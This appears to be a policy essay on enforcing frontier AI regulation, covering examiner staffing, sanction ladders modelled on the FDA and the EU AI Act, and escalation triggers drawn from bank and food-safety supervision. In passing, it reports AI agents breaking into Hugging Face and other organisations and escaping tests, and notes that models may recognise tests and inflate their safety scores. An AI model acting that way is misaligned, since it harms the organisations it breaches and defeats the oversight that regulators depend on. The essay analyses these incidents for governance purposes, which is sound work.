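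Close oversight matters more when the rules are vague. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, on the explicit condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. If the law requires a developer to "test its models adequately", an inspector can't check compliance against a list and has to see how the company tests and compare it with what others do. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules, and they want governments to build up capacity urgently. A government that adopts the principles but postpones the hiring is following only the less expensive part of their advice.

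### What an examiner would look at

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through its first year under a hypothetical federal law. Because Unicorn is only the twelfth company in the regime, it automatically gets a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners. They see its internal test results, its red-team reports (accounts of attempts to make the model misbehave), its decisions about capability thresholds, and the records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't run the company or approve its research.

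A visitor could read all of these documents in a week, but examiners who stay learn what is normal. In the scenario, they would notice if a test that used to take six weeks suddenly took two, and they would ask why.

The examiners also check Unicorn's figures on how much of its AI research it has automated. Unicorn files these every quarter, including the share of automated work that a human reviews, and the examiners separately file their own estimate. If the numbers are far apart, somebody is wrong or lying. This check takes little effort, but it only works if the examiners know the company well enough to make a decent estimate.

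A separate federal team, specialised by type of risk, tests every developer's models, so its cyber experts can see when one company's tests are weaker than another's. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and the testers then have 30 days with a version that lacks the usual safeguards. In the story, they get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own staff did and conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, though Unicorn had placed it just below.

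The scenario is fiction written by advocates of the policy, so it is unsurprising that the system works in it. Still, the division of labour is sound. Resident examiners know the company but may grow fond of it, while the testers bring their own tools and leave when they finish. Testing before internal use would also cover unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Random selection is useful here too, but for choosing records rather than companies. Suppose a developer has 400 test reports and has misreported 20 of them. An examiner who checks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The developer can't prepare for this, because it doesn't know which 60 the examiner will pick.

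But if the developer has hidden a single alarming result, the same sample has only a 15% chance of including it. Random checks are good at catching sloppy habits but will probably miss a single hidden result. To find one, the examiner should read every report on the most dangerous abilities and talk to the people who ran the tests.

Statistical targeting might also be useful inside a company. A developer's internal AI agents can produce millions of logs, far more than any team could read. Software could pick out the strangest ones for examiners, who could also read a random sample to see what the software misses.

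### How many people this would take

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A rough estimate suggests that 160 is about right. The number of companies and the team sizes below are assumptions, as is a 44-week working year.

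| | Developers | Work | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top tier** | 5 | A permanent team of 10 at each | 50 |
| **Middle tier** | 10 | Two inspections a year, each taking 6 people 6 weeks | 16 |
| **Lower tier** | 30 | One remote check a year, taking 2 people 2 weeks | 3 |
| **Model testing** | All | A team of 8 for each of the EU code's four compulsory risks | 32 |
| **Incidents, investigations, legal work, management** | All | | 30 |
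| **Total** | 45 | | 131 |

Staffing needs depend mainly on the number of companies in the top tier. Moving one more company into it adds ten people, whereas another 100 companies in the lower tier would add only nine. This supports setting a low compute threshold with light initial duties, since the regulator can monitor many small developers with few staff. It also means that the regulator must be careful about adding companies to the top tier. If all twelve companies in the Unicorn scenario had resident teams, those teams would need 120 to 144 people, or 75 to 90% of Pour Demain's 160, not counting the staff needed to test models.

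With 36 people spread in the same proportions, the regulator would have fewer than three examiners for each top-tier company and about two testers for each risk. One resignation could leave it with nobody who understood a company's cyber tests.

Councils that are short of food inspectors can delay visits to lower-risk businesses such as corner shops. An AI regulator that stopped inspecting the middle and lower tiers altogether would free only 19 of its 131 staff, so almost any serious shortage would reduce supervision of the most dangerous companies.

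A regulator could hire outside help, and the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. According to Lawfare, however, the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Outside evaluators can take over some of the model testing, but they are a poor substitute for examiners who know the company, and those the developer pays may be reluctant to upset it.

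Money shouldn't be the obstacle. If each person cost $300,000 a year including overheads, 131 people would cost about $39 million. That is less than 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, and a levy on developers could easily cover it.

Recruitment is harder, because the people who can judge a frontier model's cyber tests can usually earn far more by running them for a developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives its fictional testers special hiring and pay rules for this reason. In the scenario, examiners spend two years at the company learning to tell rigorous tests from perfunctory ones, so a regulator that wants experienced teams by the end of 2028 needs to start hiring now.

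## Building the ladder of sanctions

When an examiner finds a faked test result, the penalty available under the American AI laws is usually a small fine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much wider range of responses, even though it can't itself impose fines for most food and drug violations.

### The FDA's ladder

An FDA inspector who finds problems gives the company a written list, called a Form 483, at the end of the visit. The company has 15 working days to respond if it wants the agency to consider its response before deciding what to do next. If the problems are serious or the response is poor, the FDA sends a warning letter and posts it on its website. It can also delay approval of new products from the same plant until the company fixes the problems.

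After that, the agency has to go to court. It can ask a judge for permission to seize the products, or for an injunction ordering the company to change its methods or stop production. Many companies settle by accepting a consent decree, a negotiated plan that the judge can enforce. The decree often requires the company to hire outside experts, who must certify the repairs before the FDA lets production restart. The worst cases can lead to criminal prosecution.

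In a typical recent year, the FDA issues thousands of Form 483s and hundreds of warning letters to manufacturers, but seeks at most a few dozen seizures and injunctions. This steep decline matches the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but an agency that was too timid to use severe sanctions would produce the same pattern.

The Philips case shows what the upper levels look like in practice. In June 2021 the company recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam inside could crumble and patients might inhale it. FDA inspectors issued Philips a Form 483 that November, and in April 2024 the company accepted a consent decree. Philips had to stop selling new machines in the United States until it met the decree's conditions, but it could keep servicing the machines patients already had, so the sanction hurt the company without taking away anyone's treatment. The decree came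 almost three years after the recall, which is long enough for several generations of AI models.

Sanctions worked less well when Abbott's infant formula plant in Michigan closed in February 2022, after infants who had drunk its formula fell ill. The closure made a national shortage much worse. By May the government was flying in formula from abroad while the FDA and Abbott agreed a consent decree that would let the plant reopen. Switching off a widely used AI model would do similar damage, so an AI regulator could more easily use a sanction like the one on Philips, which stops new sales without cutting off existing customers.

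The warning letter is probably the easiest of these tools to copy. It costs the agency very little, and investors and business customers read it. Hygiene grades for restaurants may not have reduced food poisoning, but a bank choosing an AI supplier has lawyers and security staff who would look up a warning letter. Other developers would also learn what the regulator considers a breach. Before publishing a letter, the regulator would have to remove details that could help an attacker and let the developer respond, because a later correction rarely gets as much attention as the original accusation.

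### The EU's powers, from dialogue to recall

People also use "pyramid" for something wider than a ladder of sanctions. Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, classifies the full range of AI governance, from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial, and also calls for attention to skills, competition and infrastructure. This taxonomy helps a government decide which kinds of policy to have, but a regulator responding to one company that has broken one rule needs a shorter list of options.

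The EU's list for AI looks like this:

| Response | What the European Commission can do | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | Discuss a developer's practices, informally or in a structured dialogue before stronger steps | Technical dialogues for over a year |
| **Information request** | Demand documents and answers | First sent in August |
| **Evaluation** | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
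| **Binding commitments** | Make a developer's promises legally enforceable | None announced |
| **Required measures** | Tell a developer to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| **Fine** | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| **Restriction, withdrawal or recall** | Limit a model's availability or take it off the market | None, but a spokesman has publicly raised it |

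The Commission doesn't have to take these in order. Under European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules it adopted in July, it can investigate and request measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. (It also has interim powers for urgent cases.)

The same rules strengthen the Commission's power to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer can't see the tests and will find it hard to prepare a model for them.

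Binding commitments are the closest thing to a consent decree. If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or if it closed them based on misleading information.

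Before it fines a developer, the Commission has to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same cap, 3% of turnover, for withholding information or refusing access to a model as for other breaches, although Lawfare gives a cap of 1% for those two breaches. An equal cap is better because a lower penalty for hiding evidence would give developers a reason to hide it.

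The EU's ladder has two gaps. First, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Second, the EU has no routine equivalent of the FDA's published warning letter. A developer's customers may never learn that it received an information request, and the public may hear nothing until the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission could fill this second gap by publishing short findings, with a deadline for fixing each problem.

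### What the Commission has done since August

Accounts of the first information requests disagree about when the Commission sent them and to how many companies. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests to the press.

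TIC's en la Web also mentions more than 30 companies, but that number refers to the copyright questions. The Commission sent its safety questions to an undisclosed number of the most advanced developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a developer ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the developer for not answering.

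The Commission's warnings became sharper after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

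dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

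The Commission said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could follow in December or January.

The Act may not apply to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test, and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, none of the Commission's sanctions will apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does.

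A little evidence suggests that the Commission needed its formal powers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that in March, before those powers applied, an AI Office official complained that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. One official's remark doesn't prove much, but it is what the theory predicts when a regulator lacks formal powers.

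Speed is a bigger worry. The Commission took until October to question the two companies formally about attacks they had disclosed in the summer. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a fine would take far longer. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, proceedings that begin in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, when the model would probably no longer be in use.

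### Fines in American laws and bills

The three American state laws rely on civil fines, which the state attorney general has to seek. Legislators reduced the fines considerably from earlier proposals. An earlier California bill would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law California eventually passed caps fines at $1 million per violation.

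An earlier version of New York's law had penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the industry association CCIA. California's percentages would give the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train. The final version reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois copied it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the Illinois law was signed, the attorney general who will enforce it said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

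| | First violation | Repeat violation | Does the limit grow with the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| **New York and Illinois** | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | No |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | Yes |
| **Anthropic's proposal** | Not specified | Higher | Yes |

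The FRONTIER Act's daily fines, which the Office of Rep. Trahan describes, are an improvement for continuing breaches. A developer that is 90 days late in hiring its auditor could owe $90 million, and the growing fine gives it a reason to hurry. Daily fines are less effective against a single lie in a report. If a developer defies an emergency order, the bill provides for larger daily fines, and criminal liability for wilful violations.

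A flat daily fine is also far harsher on small companies. The smallest company in the bill's "large" tier has annual revenue of just over $50 million, so 50 days of maximum fines would take nearly all of it. At the same rate, it would take 186 years for the fines to equal the annual revenue of a $68 billion company. An attorney general can seek less than the maximum from a small company but can't exceed it for a very large one.

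The federal government's September 2026 accord is voluntary, so it adds no fines. A developer that breaks its promises may lose some of the government's goodwill, which matters more to a company that wants federal contracts.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed fining developers that fail to run the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global annual revenue. The regulator might also fine developers for releasing models with poorly controlled risks, and ban further releases until they had corrected their violations. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

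Anthropic is proposing fines that it would be liable for itself, which is unusual for a company. But it already publishes a safety framework and regular risk reports, so a rival that does less would probably be fined first. The proposal says the fines would scale with revenue but gives no percentages, so they could be 0.01% of revenue or 10%. One optional safeguard would let the regulator act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. The regulator would then be unable to act if the evaluator missed the danger and the company's paperwork was complete.

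Tying fines to revenue and raising them for repeat violations are good ideas. A hypothetical law could start at 0.25% of revenue, double the fine for each repeat within three years, and cap it at 3%. A company with €40 billion in revenue would pay €100 million for the first violation, then €200 million, €400 million and €800 million, and would reach the €1.2 billion cap at the fifth.

### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

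In the standard economic model, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

**expected penalty = chance of detection × fine**

A developer that earns $17 billion a quarter takes in about $128,000 a minute, so it earns back a $1 million fine in about eight minutes and New York's $3 million in less than 25. If the state detects one violation in five, the expected penalty for a first violation is $200,000, which may well be less than the salary of the person who would have written the missing report. An attorney general might be able to count several violations in one episode, but it would take a great many to make the total significant relative to the developer's revenue.

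By contrast, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in turnover, or €240 million in expectation at the same one-in-five chance of detection. That is enough to deter a developer from skipping a €50 million testing programme, unless skipping the tests lets it launch early and earn an extra €500 million.

The EU could deter the early launch by raising the maximum fine above €2.5 billion, which is 6.25% of this company's turnover, or the regulator could do so by raising the chance of detection to a little over 40%. Better detection is probably cheaper and easier to pass. A staff of 131 examiners and testers might cost $39 million a year, and raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% would add €240 million to this company's expected penalty. The AI Office's new whistleblower and complaint tools, which Mätzler mentions, should also make detection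 more likely.

All of this assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission usually imposed a quarter of it, the expected penalty would fall to €60 million. The cap also depends on the previous year's turnover, which is a problem in an industry that grows this fast. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the most it can be fined in the second year is €300 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover.

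By the same arithmetic, a regulator that discovers few hidden breaches has to punish concealment many times more severely than the breaches themselves. Suppose the fine for a reported breach is €50 million, and the regulator would discover one in five hidden breaches. Hiding a breach would save the developer money on average unless the fine for concealment was more than €250 million. A cap of $1 million or $3 million on every kind of violation leaves no room for such a difference in fines.

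The model leaves out some factors, most of which would make fines look more effective. For example, a fined developer may also lose customers, and its staff may be embarrassed. But a legislature shouldn't rely on embarrassment to make a fine of eight minutes' revenue an effective deterrent.

### What money can't deter

Fines work poorly when the potential gain is large enough. A developer that believes its next model will decide who leads the industry will weigh a fine of 3% of last year's turnover against most of the industry's future profits, and no plausible fine would deter it.

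Fines also do little to fix problems a company doesn't know about. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should break into Hugging Face, so no manager had a gain to weigh against a penalty. The prospect of a fine might have made the company more careful in general, but nobody would have learned from it which part of the test environment was weak.

Another difficulty is that the shareholders pay the fine, perhaps two years later, when the executive who cut the tests short may have left for a competitor.

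Wells Fargo's experience suggests that limiting a company's growth works better than fining it. In 2016 regulators fined the American bank $185 million, about three days' profit, because its staff had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its management, and lifted the limit only in June 2025. Customers kept their accounts throughout, but the bank couldn't expand while its competitors did. The limit lasted seven years, so this sanction doesn't guarantee quick reform.

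For an AI developer, the equivalent is a freeze on new releases. When developers are racing each other, a freeze deters them more than a fine does because they are short of time. If a new model would bring in €1 billion a month, a three-month freeze would cost the developer €3 billion, two and a half times the maximum EU fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover. People who depend on the current model could keep using it during the freeze.

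A freeze should exempt security fixes, since a new version is sometimes safer than the old one. If the breach happened inside the company, the freeze should also cover new internal uses of a model. Otherwise the developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its research, which was arguably the more dangerous use. The main objection to a freeze is that it helps competitors, including less careful ones. That is a good reason to keep it short, end it when the developer has fixed the problem, and not use it for late paperwork.

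An outside monitor suits a developer that means well but has poor internal systems. The monitor works inside the company for a year or two, checks that it is making the repairs it promised, and reports to the regulator. The developer pays for the monitor but shouldn't be able to choose it alone. Unlike a fine, a monitor puts someone in the company who might notice the weak test environment.

Put together, a ladder for frontier developers might have these rungs:

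1. A private finding, with a date for fixing the problem.
2. A published warning letter.
3. Repeat tests by an outside evaluator, at the developer's expense.
4. A fixed daily fine for late reports and other simple breaches.
5. A fine linked to revenue, which rises with repetition and is much larger for concealment.
6. An outside monitor.
7. A freeze on new releases and new internal uses.
8. Restriction or withdrawal of a model already on the market.

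The EU could build most of this ladder with its existing powers, using binding commitments for the monitor and market restrictions for a freeze on releases. The fixed daily fines would probably need new legislation. American states lack most of the ladder. A state attorney general could still ask for an outside monitor when settling a case, and a developer with an upcoming product launch might well agree. It would have less reason to agree if the most a court could impose was a $1 million fine.

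## Deciding when to move up or down the ladder

A legislature can require a regulator to move to the next sanction when a measurement crosses a set threshold or a firm misses a deadline, or it can leave the decision to supervisors. Banking regulators have tried both. Fixed triggers have worked badly when they relied on measurements that lagged behind events, and supervisors using their own judgement have done badly when they felt they needed a great deal of evidence before acting. An AI regulator can count missed deadlines and repeated violations much more reliably than it can measure danger, so its fixed triggers should mostly depend on those counts.

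### Prompt corrective action in American banking

In the 1980s American regulators let many failing banks stay open while their losses grew. GAO, Congress's audit office, judged in *Bank Supervision* that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. Regulators tend to save those measures for the worst banks, which should have made the measures look less effective, so the finding deserves some weight despite the small sample. GAO recommended "tripwires" that would force regulators to act, and in 1991 Congress created a system called prompt corrective action.

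A U.S. law, *12 USC 1831o*, sorts banks into five categories by capital. The percentages in the first four rows below are total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Banks also have to pass other capital tests, and the worst result decides the category.

| Category | Capital | What the bank must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well capitalised** | 10% or more | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
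| **Adequately capitalised** | 8 to 10% | Get a waiver before taking deposits through brokers | Decide on the waiver |
| **Undercapitalised** | Under 8% | File a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days; limit its growth; stop paying dividends | Monitor the bank closely and rule on the plan |
| **Significantly undercapitalised** | Under 6% | Get permission for executives' bonuses and pay rises | Impose at least one further measure, such as a share sale, a merger or new management |
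| **Critically undercapitalised** | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Stop most payments on its subordinated debt after 60 days | Put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, or justify an alternative |

A bank whose ratio slips to 7.5% has to file a plan and limit its growth, even if its examiner likes the managers and expects the bank to recover. If further losses take the ratio down to 5.5%, the regulator must take stronger action.

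When a bank falls into the lowest tier, "critically undercapitalised", the regulator must close it within 90 days unless the deposit insurer agrees that another course would work better. They must document why, and they can renew the exception. But if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that tier, the law generally requires the regulator to appoint a receiver.

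A regulator can also use its judgement to treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were one category lower, but it can't use this power to declare a bank critically undercapitalised.

The 2008 financial crisis severely tested capital-based triggers for bank supervision. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counts more than 300 bank failures from 2007 onward, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. According to American Banker, GAO concluded that the triggers did little to save troubled banks or contain the cost, because capital lags other signs of a bank's health. For example, a bank may make bad loans in 2005 and see borrowers fall behind in 2007, but its capital ratio falls only when it records the losses in 2008.

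The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately. It attributed the disappointing results to the limits of a system based on capital and to the speed of the economic collapse. The triggers came too late, but the system may still have reduced losses, since regulators without it might have left the same banks open for longer. GAO advised regulators to consider adding earlier triggers, tied to unsafe practices, rather than abandoning the system.

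### The Bank of England's stages

The Bank of England relies much more on judgement. Its Prudential Regulation Authority puts every bank it supervises into one of five stages, according to how close the bank is to failing. Stage 1 means a low risk to the bank's survival, and stage 2 means a moderate one. At stage 3 the bank is at risk unless it acts, at stage 4 the risk is imminent, and at stage 5 the authorities are winding it up or resolving it.

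Supervisors consider the bank's business model, management, controls and access to cash as well as its capital. They review its stage at least once a year, and again after any major development. Each move up brings closer supervision of the bank and more preparation for its possible failure. At stage 3, for example, supervisors may require new managers or restrict dividends.

This system can catch a bank that has plenty of capital and terrible management, which a capital trigger would miss. The drawback is that no numerical threshold triggers a move, so an unsure supervisor can leave the bank at stage 2 and look again next year. The authority doesn't routinely publish a bank's stage, so outsiders can't easily check whether it moves banks early enough.

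### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until shortly before it failed on 10 March 2023, so prompt corrective action did not help and intervention depended on the supervisors' judgement. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own work and concluded that when supervisors identified weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

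Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Twelve were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more urgent of the two kinds, and the oldest of these had been unresolved for 33 months, since June 2020.

The Federal Reserve describes how the delay built up. The bank grew so fast that in February 2021 its supervision moved from the team for regional banks to the team for large ones. The first team had rated it satisfactory every year. By November 2021 the new team had found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits, and it considered rating the bank's governance deficient. Officials decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only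 a few months earlier. They waited for another examination and issued the deficient rating in August 2022.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, that rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take at least informal enforcement action. Here that meant a memorandum of understanding, the mildest form of enforcement, which had to pass through the San Francisco branch, the Washington staff, their lawyers and the California state regulator. It was still a draft 205 days later, when the bank failed, although supervisors had made 31 findings.

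Staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. The Federal Reserve says this shift in policy seems to have played a role in the outcome, though it is difficult to judge how large a role.

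Some people doubt that tougher supervision is the answer. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that examiners had begun to act like management consultants and had lost sight of financial risks. The open findings on Silicon Valley Bank give this view some support. By a rough count, 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security. Only one concerned the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, a major cause of its failure, and examiners opened it four months before the bank collapsed. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also recommended guidance on a more balanced approach that covers both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

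An AI examiner could make the same mistake by writing 30 findings about documentation and one about a model that can attack a power grid. A trigger that counted open findings would give all 31 the same weight.

### Boar's Head: 69 violations and no alarm

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Agriculture Department, can close a meat plant by suspending inspection, because the plant can't legally operate without it. In late 2022 FSIS assessed the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The lawyer Marler, in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*, reproduces the assessment, which describes major deficiencies that "could pose imminent threat to product" but concludes, "No follow up visit is necessary."

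Inspectors recorded 69 violations at the Boar's Head plant in about a year, according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*. FSIS (2024) lists 35 of them from the six months to mid-July 2024, including black mould, flies around vats of pickle, dripping condensation, and meat residue on equipment that staff had supposedly cleaned. FSIS took no enforcement action against the plant in those six months. Food Safety News (2024) relays a *New York Times* report that the department could have taken measures ranging from a warning letter to a suspension.

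People began falling ill in May 2024 with listeriosis, a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous to older people. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) gives the final toll as 61 people ill and ten dead. FSIS suspended the liverwurst line on 25 July and the whole plant four days later.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had recognised the pattern but struggled to act on it, while the system at Jarratt was poor at detecting patterns. The plant had to restore sanitary conditions after each violation, but FSIS said in its review that inspectors should also have been equipped to ask whether repeated violations pointed to a wider failure.

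The automatic alert didn't flag Jarratt. FSIS uses an algorithm to pick out plants with high rates of violations related to public health, and Jarratt's rate from April to June 2024 was 1.47%, below the early-warning level of 2.49%. The alert used this narrower measure rather than the plant's overall violation rate, which was 3.34% of all checks for the half-year. That was roughly two and a half times the national rate of about 1.3% in FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* for the 2022 fiscal year.

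FSIS also tested samples of the plant's products every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and didn't find the listeria. Even if 5% of the plant's packages were contaminated, 12 random samples would miss the problem 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). An AI regulator should be careful about letting a few good test results outweigh a long record of careless work.

State employees did the inspections for FSIS, which has since tightened its oversight of such arrangements. The review doesn't show that federal inspectors would have acted sooner.

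### Triggers based on time and repetition

Simple rules might have prompted earlier action in both cases. Suppose the Federal Reserve had been required to escalate whenever a matter requiring immediate attention stayed open for six months. The two urgent findings about the bank's access to cash dated from 2 November 2021, so the rule would have forced action in May 2022, ten months before the failure. A one-year limit would have forced action only four months before the failure. Earlier action might not have saved the bank, but it would have given the managers more time to raise money.

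Inspectors at Jarratt recorded meat residue on 3 February, 29 February and 14 March. If three violations of the same kind within six months had triggered a senior review, it would have begun weeks before the first illnesses. But the rule would also trigger reviews at many ordinary plants. At the national rate, a plant with as many checks as Jarratt would have about 14 violations in six months. A regulator would need to test the rule on past records before adopting it.

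For frontier developers, the rules could be:

- If a developer misses the deadline for fixing a finding, its case moves up one rung.
- A third finding about the same weakness within six months sends the developer's whole record to a senior official outside the examination team, who has 14 days to decide whether to escalate.
- A named official can delay an escalation once, for up to 30 days, and must record the reasons.

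The last rule leaves room for judgement but requires somebody to sign any decision not to act. The Federal Reserve had a presumption in favour of enforcement but no firm deadline, and it had very little effect.

If these rules start a clock for every finding, an examiner may be tempted to avoid writing one down, or to close it before the developer has fixed the problem. The regulator should have a second team recheck some closed findings. With only a few dozen developers, this wouldn't take many people.

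### Whether AI could have automatic buffers

A bolder idea is to tighten safeguards automatically as danger rises. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the bank-capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to AI systems that developers use internally. Just as a bank with riskier assets needs more capital, a developer with a riskier internal system would need more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment.

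The first of the three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

**ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the upper end of each score's range, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10^25, above an illustrative top-tier threshold of 5 × 10^25.

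Penalizing developers for secrecy in this way is a good idea, but the measure isn't ready. Compute can be counted, with some difficulty, but there is no agreed scale for autonomy or reach. The lower ends of Mehta's ranges would give 1.65 × 10^25, barely a quarter of the upper figure.

Because the scores are relative, the agent could also leave the top tier without becoming any safer. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the agent's autonomy score would halve and its ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier. Reach scores can understate risk too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment, where their reach would have appeared small. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum reach score for highly capable models.

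Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), the second measure, counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
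| **Total** | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires at least 1,000 weighted hours, so the model needs more testing. This is the easiest of the three to measure today because testers can keep timesheets. But the weights are placeholders, and the result depends on them. If the weight for the developer's own staff were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass. With the original weights, the developer could also pass by having its staff log another 1,374 hours, with no additional outside testing. The formula also doesn't specify how to convert an AI agent's attacks on the model into expert hours.

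The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long, unfamiliar tasks. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. A developer could calculate such a score now with its own tests, but scores from different developers would not be comparable until they all used the same tests. Models that recognise when they are being tested could also get inflated scores.

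Mehta acknowledges that capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check and that the metrics risk giving false assurance, and therefore treats the metrics as measures to calibrate in a voluntary pilot. That seems right, and a legislature shouldn't attach fines to any of the three metrics until the pilot produces results.

The responses in Mehta's example are more useful than the scores. The developer has to isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its access to software that feeds other products, stop expanding its use, and arrange an independent evaluation. These precautions match the hazard, so they belong to the developer's tier rather than to the enforcement pyramid.

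Mehta would also tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry are rising fast and relax them when progress slows. A public index would track the pace. The regulator could depart from the index but would have to explain its decision with reference to it, which is a sensible compromise between an automatic trigger and the regulator's judgement. Bank regulators use a similar system for the extra capital that banks build up during credit booms.

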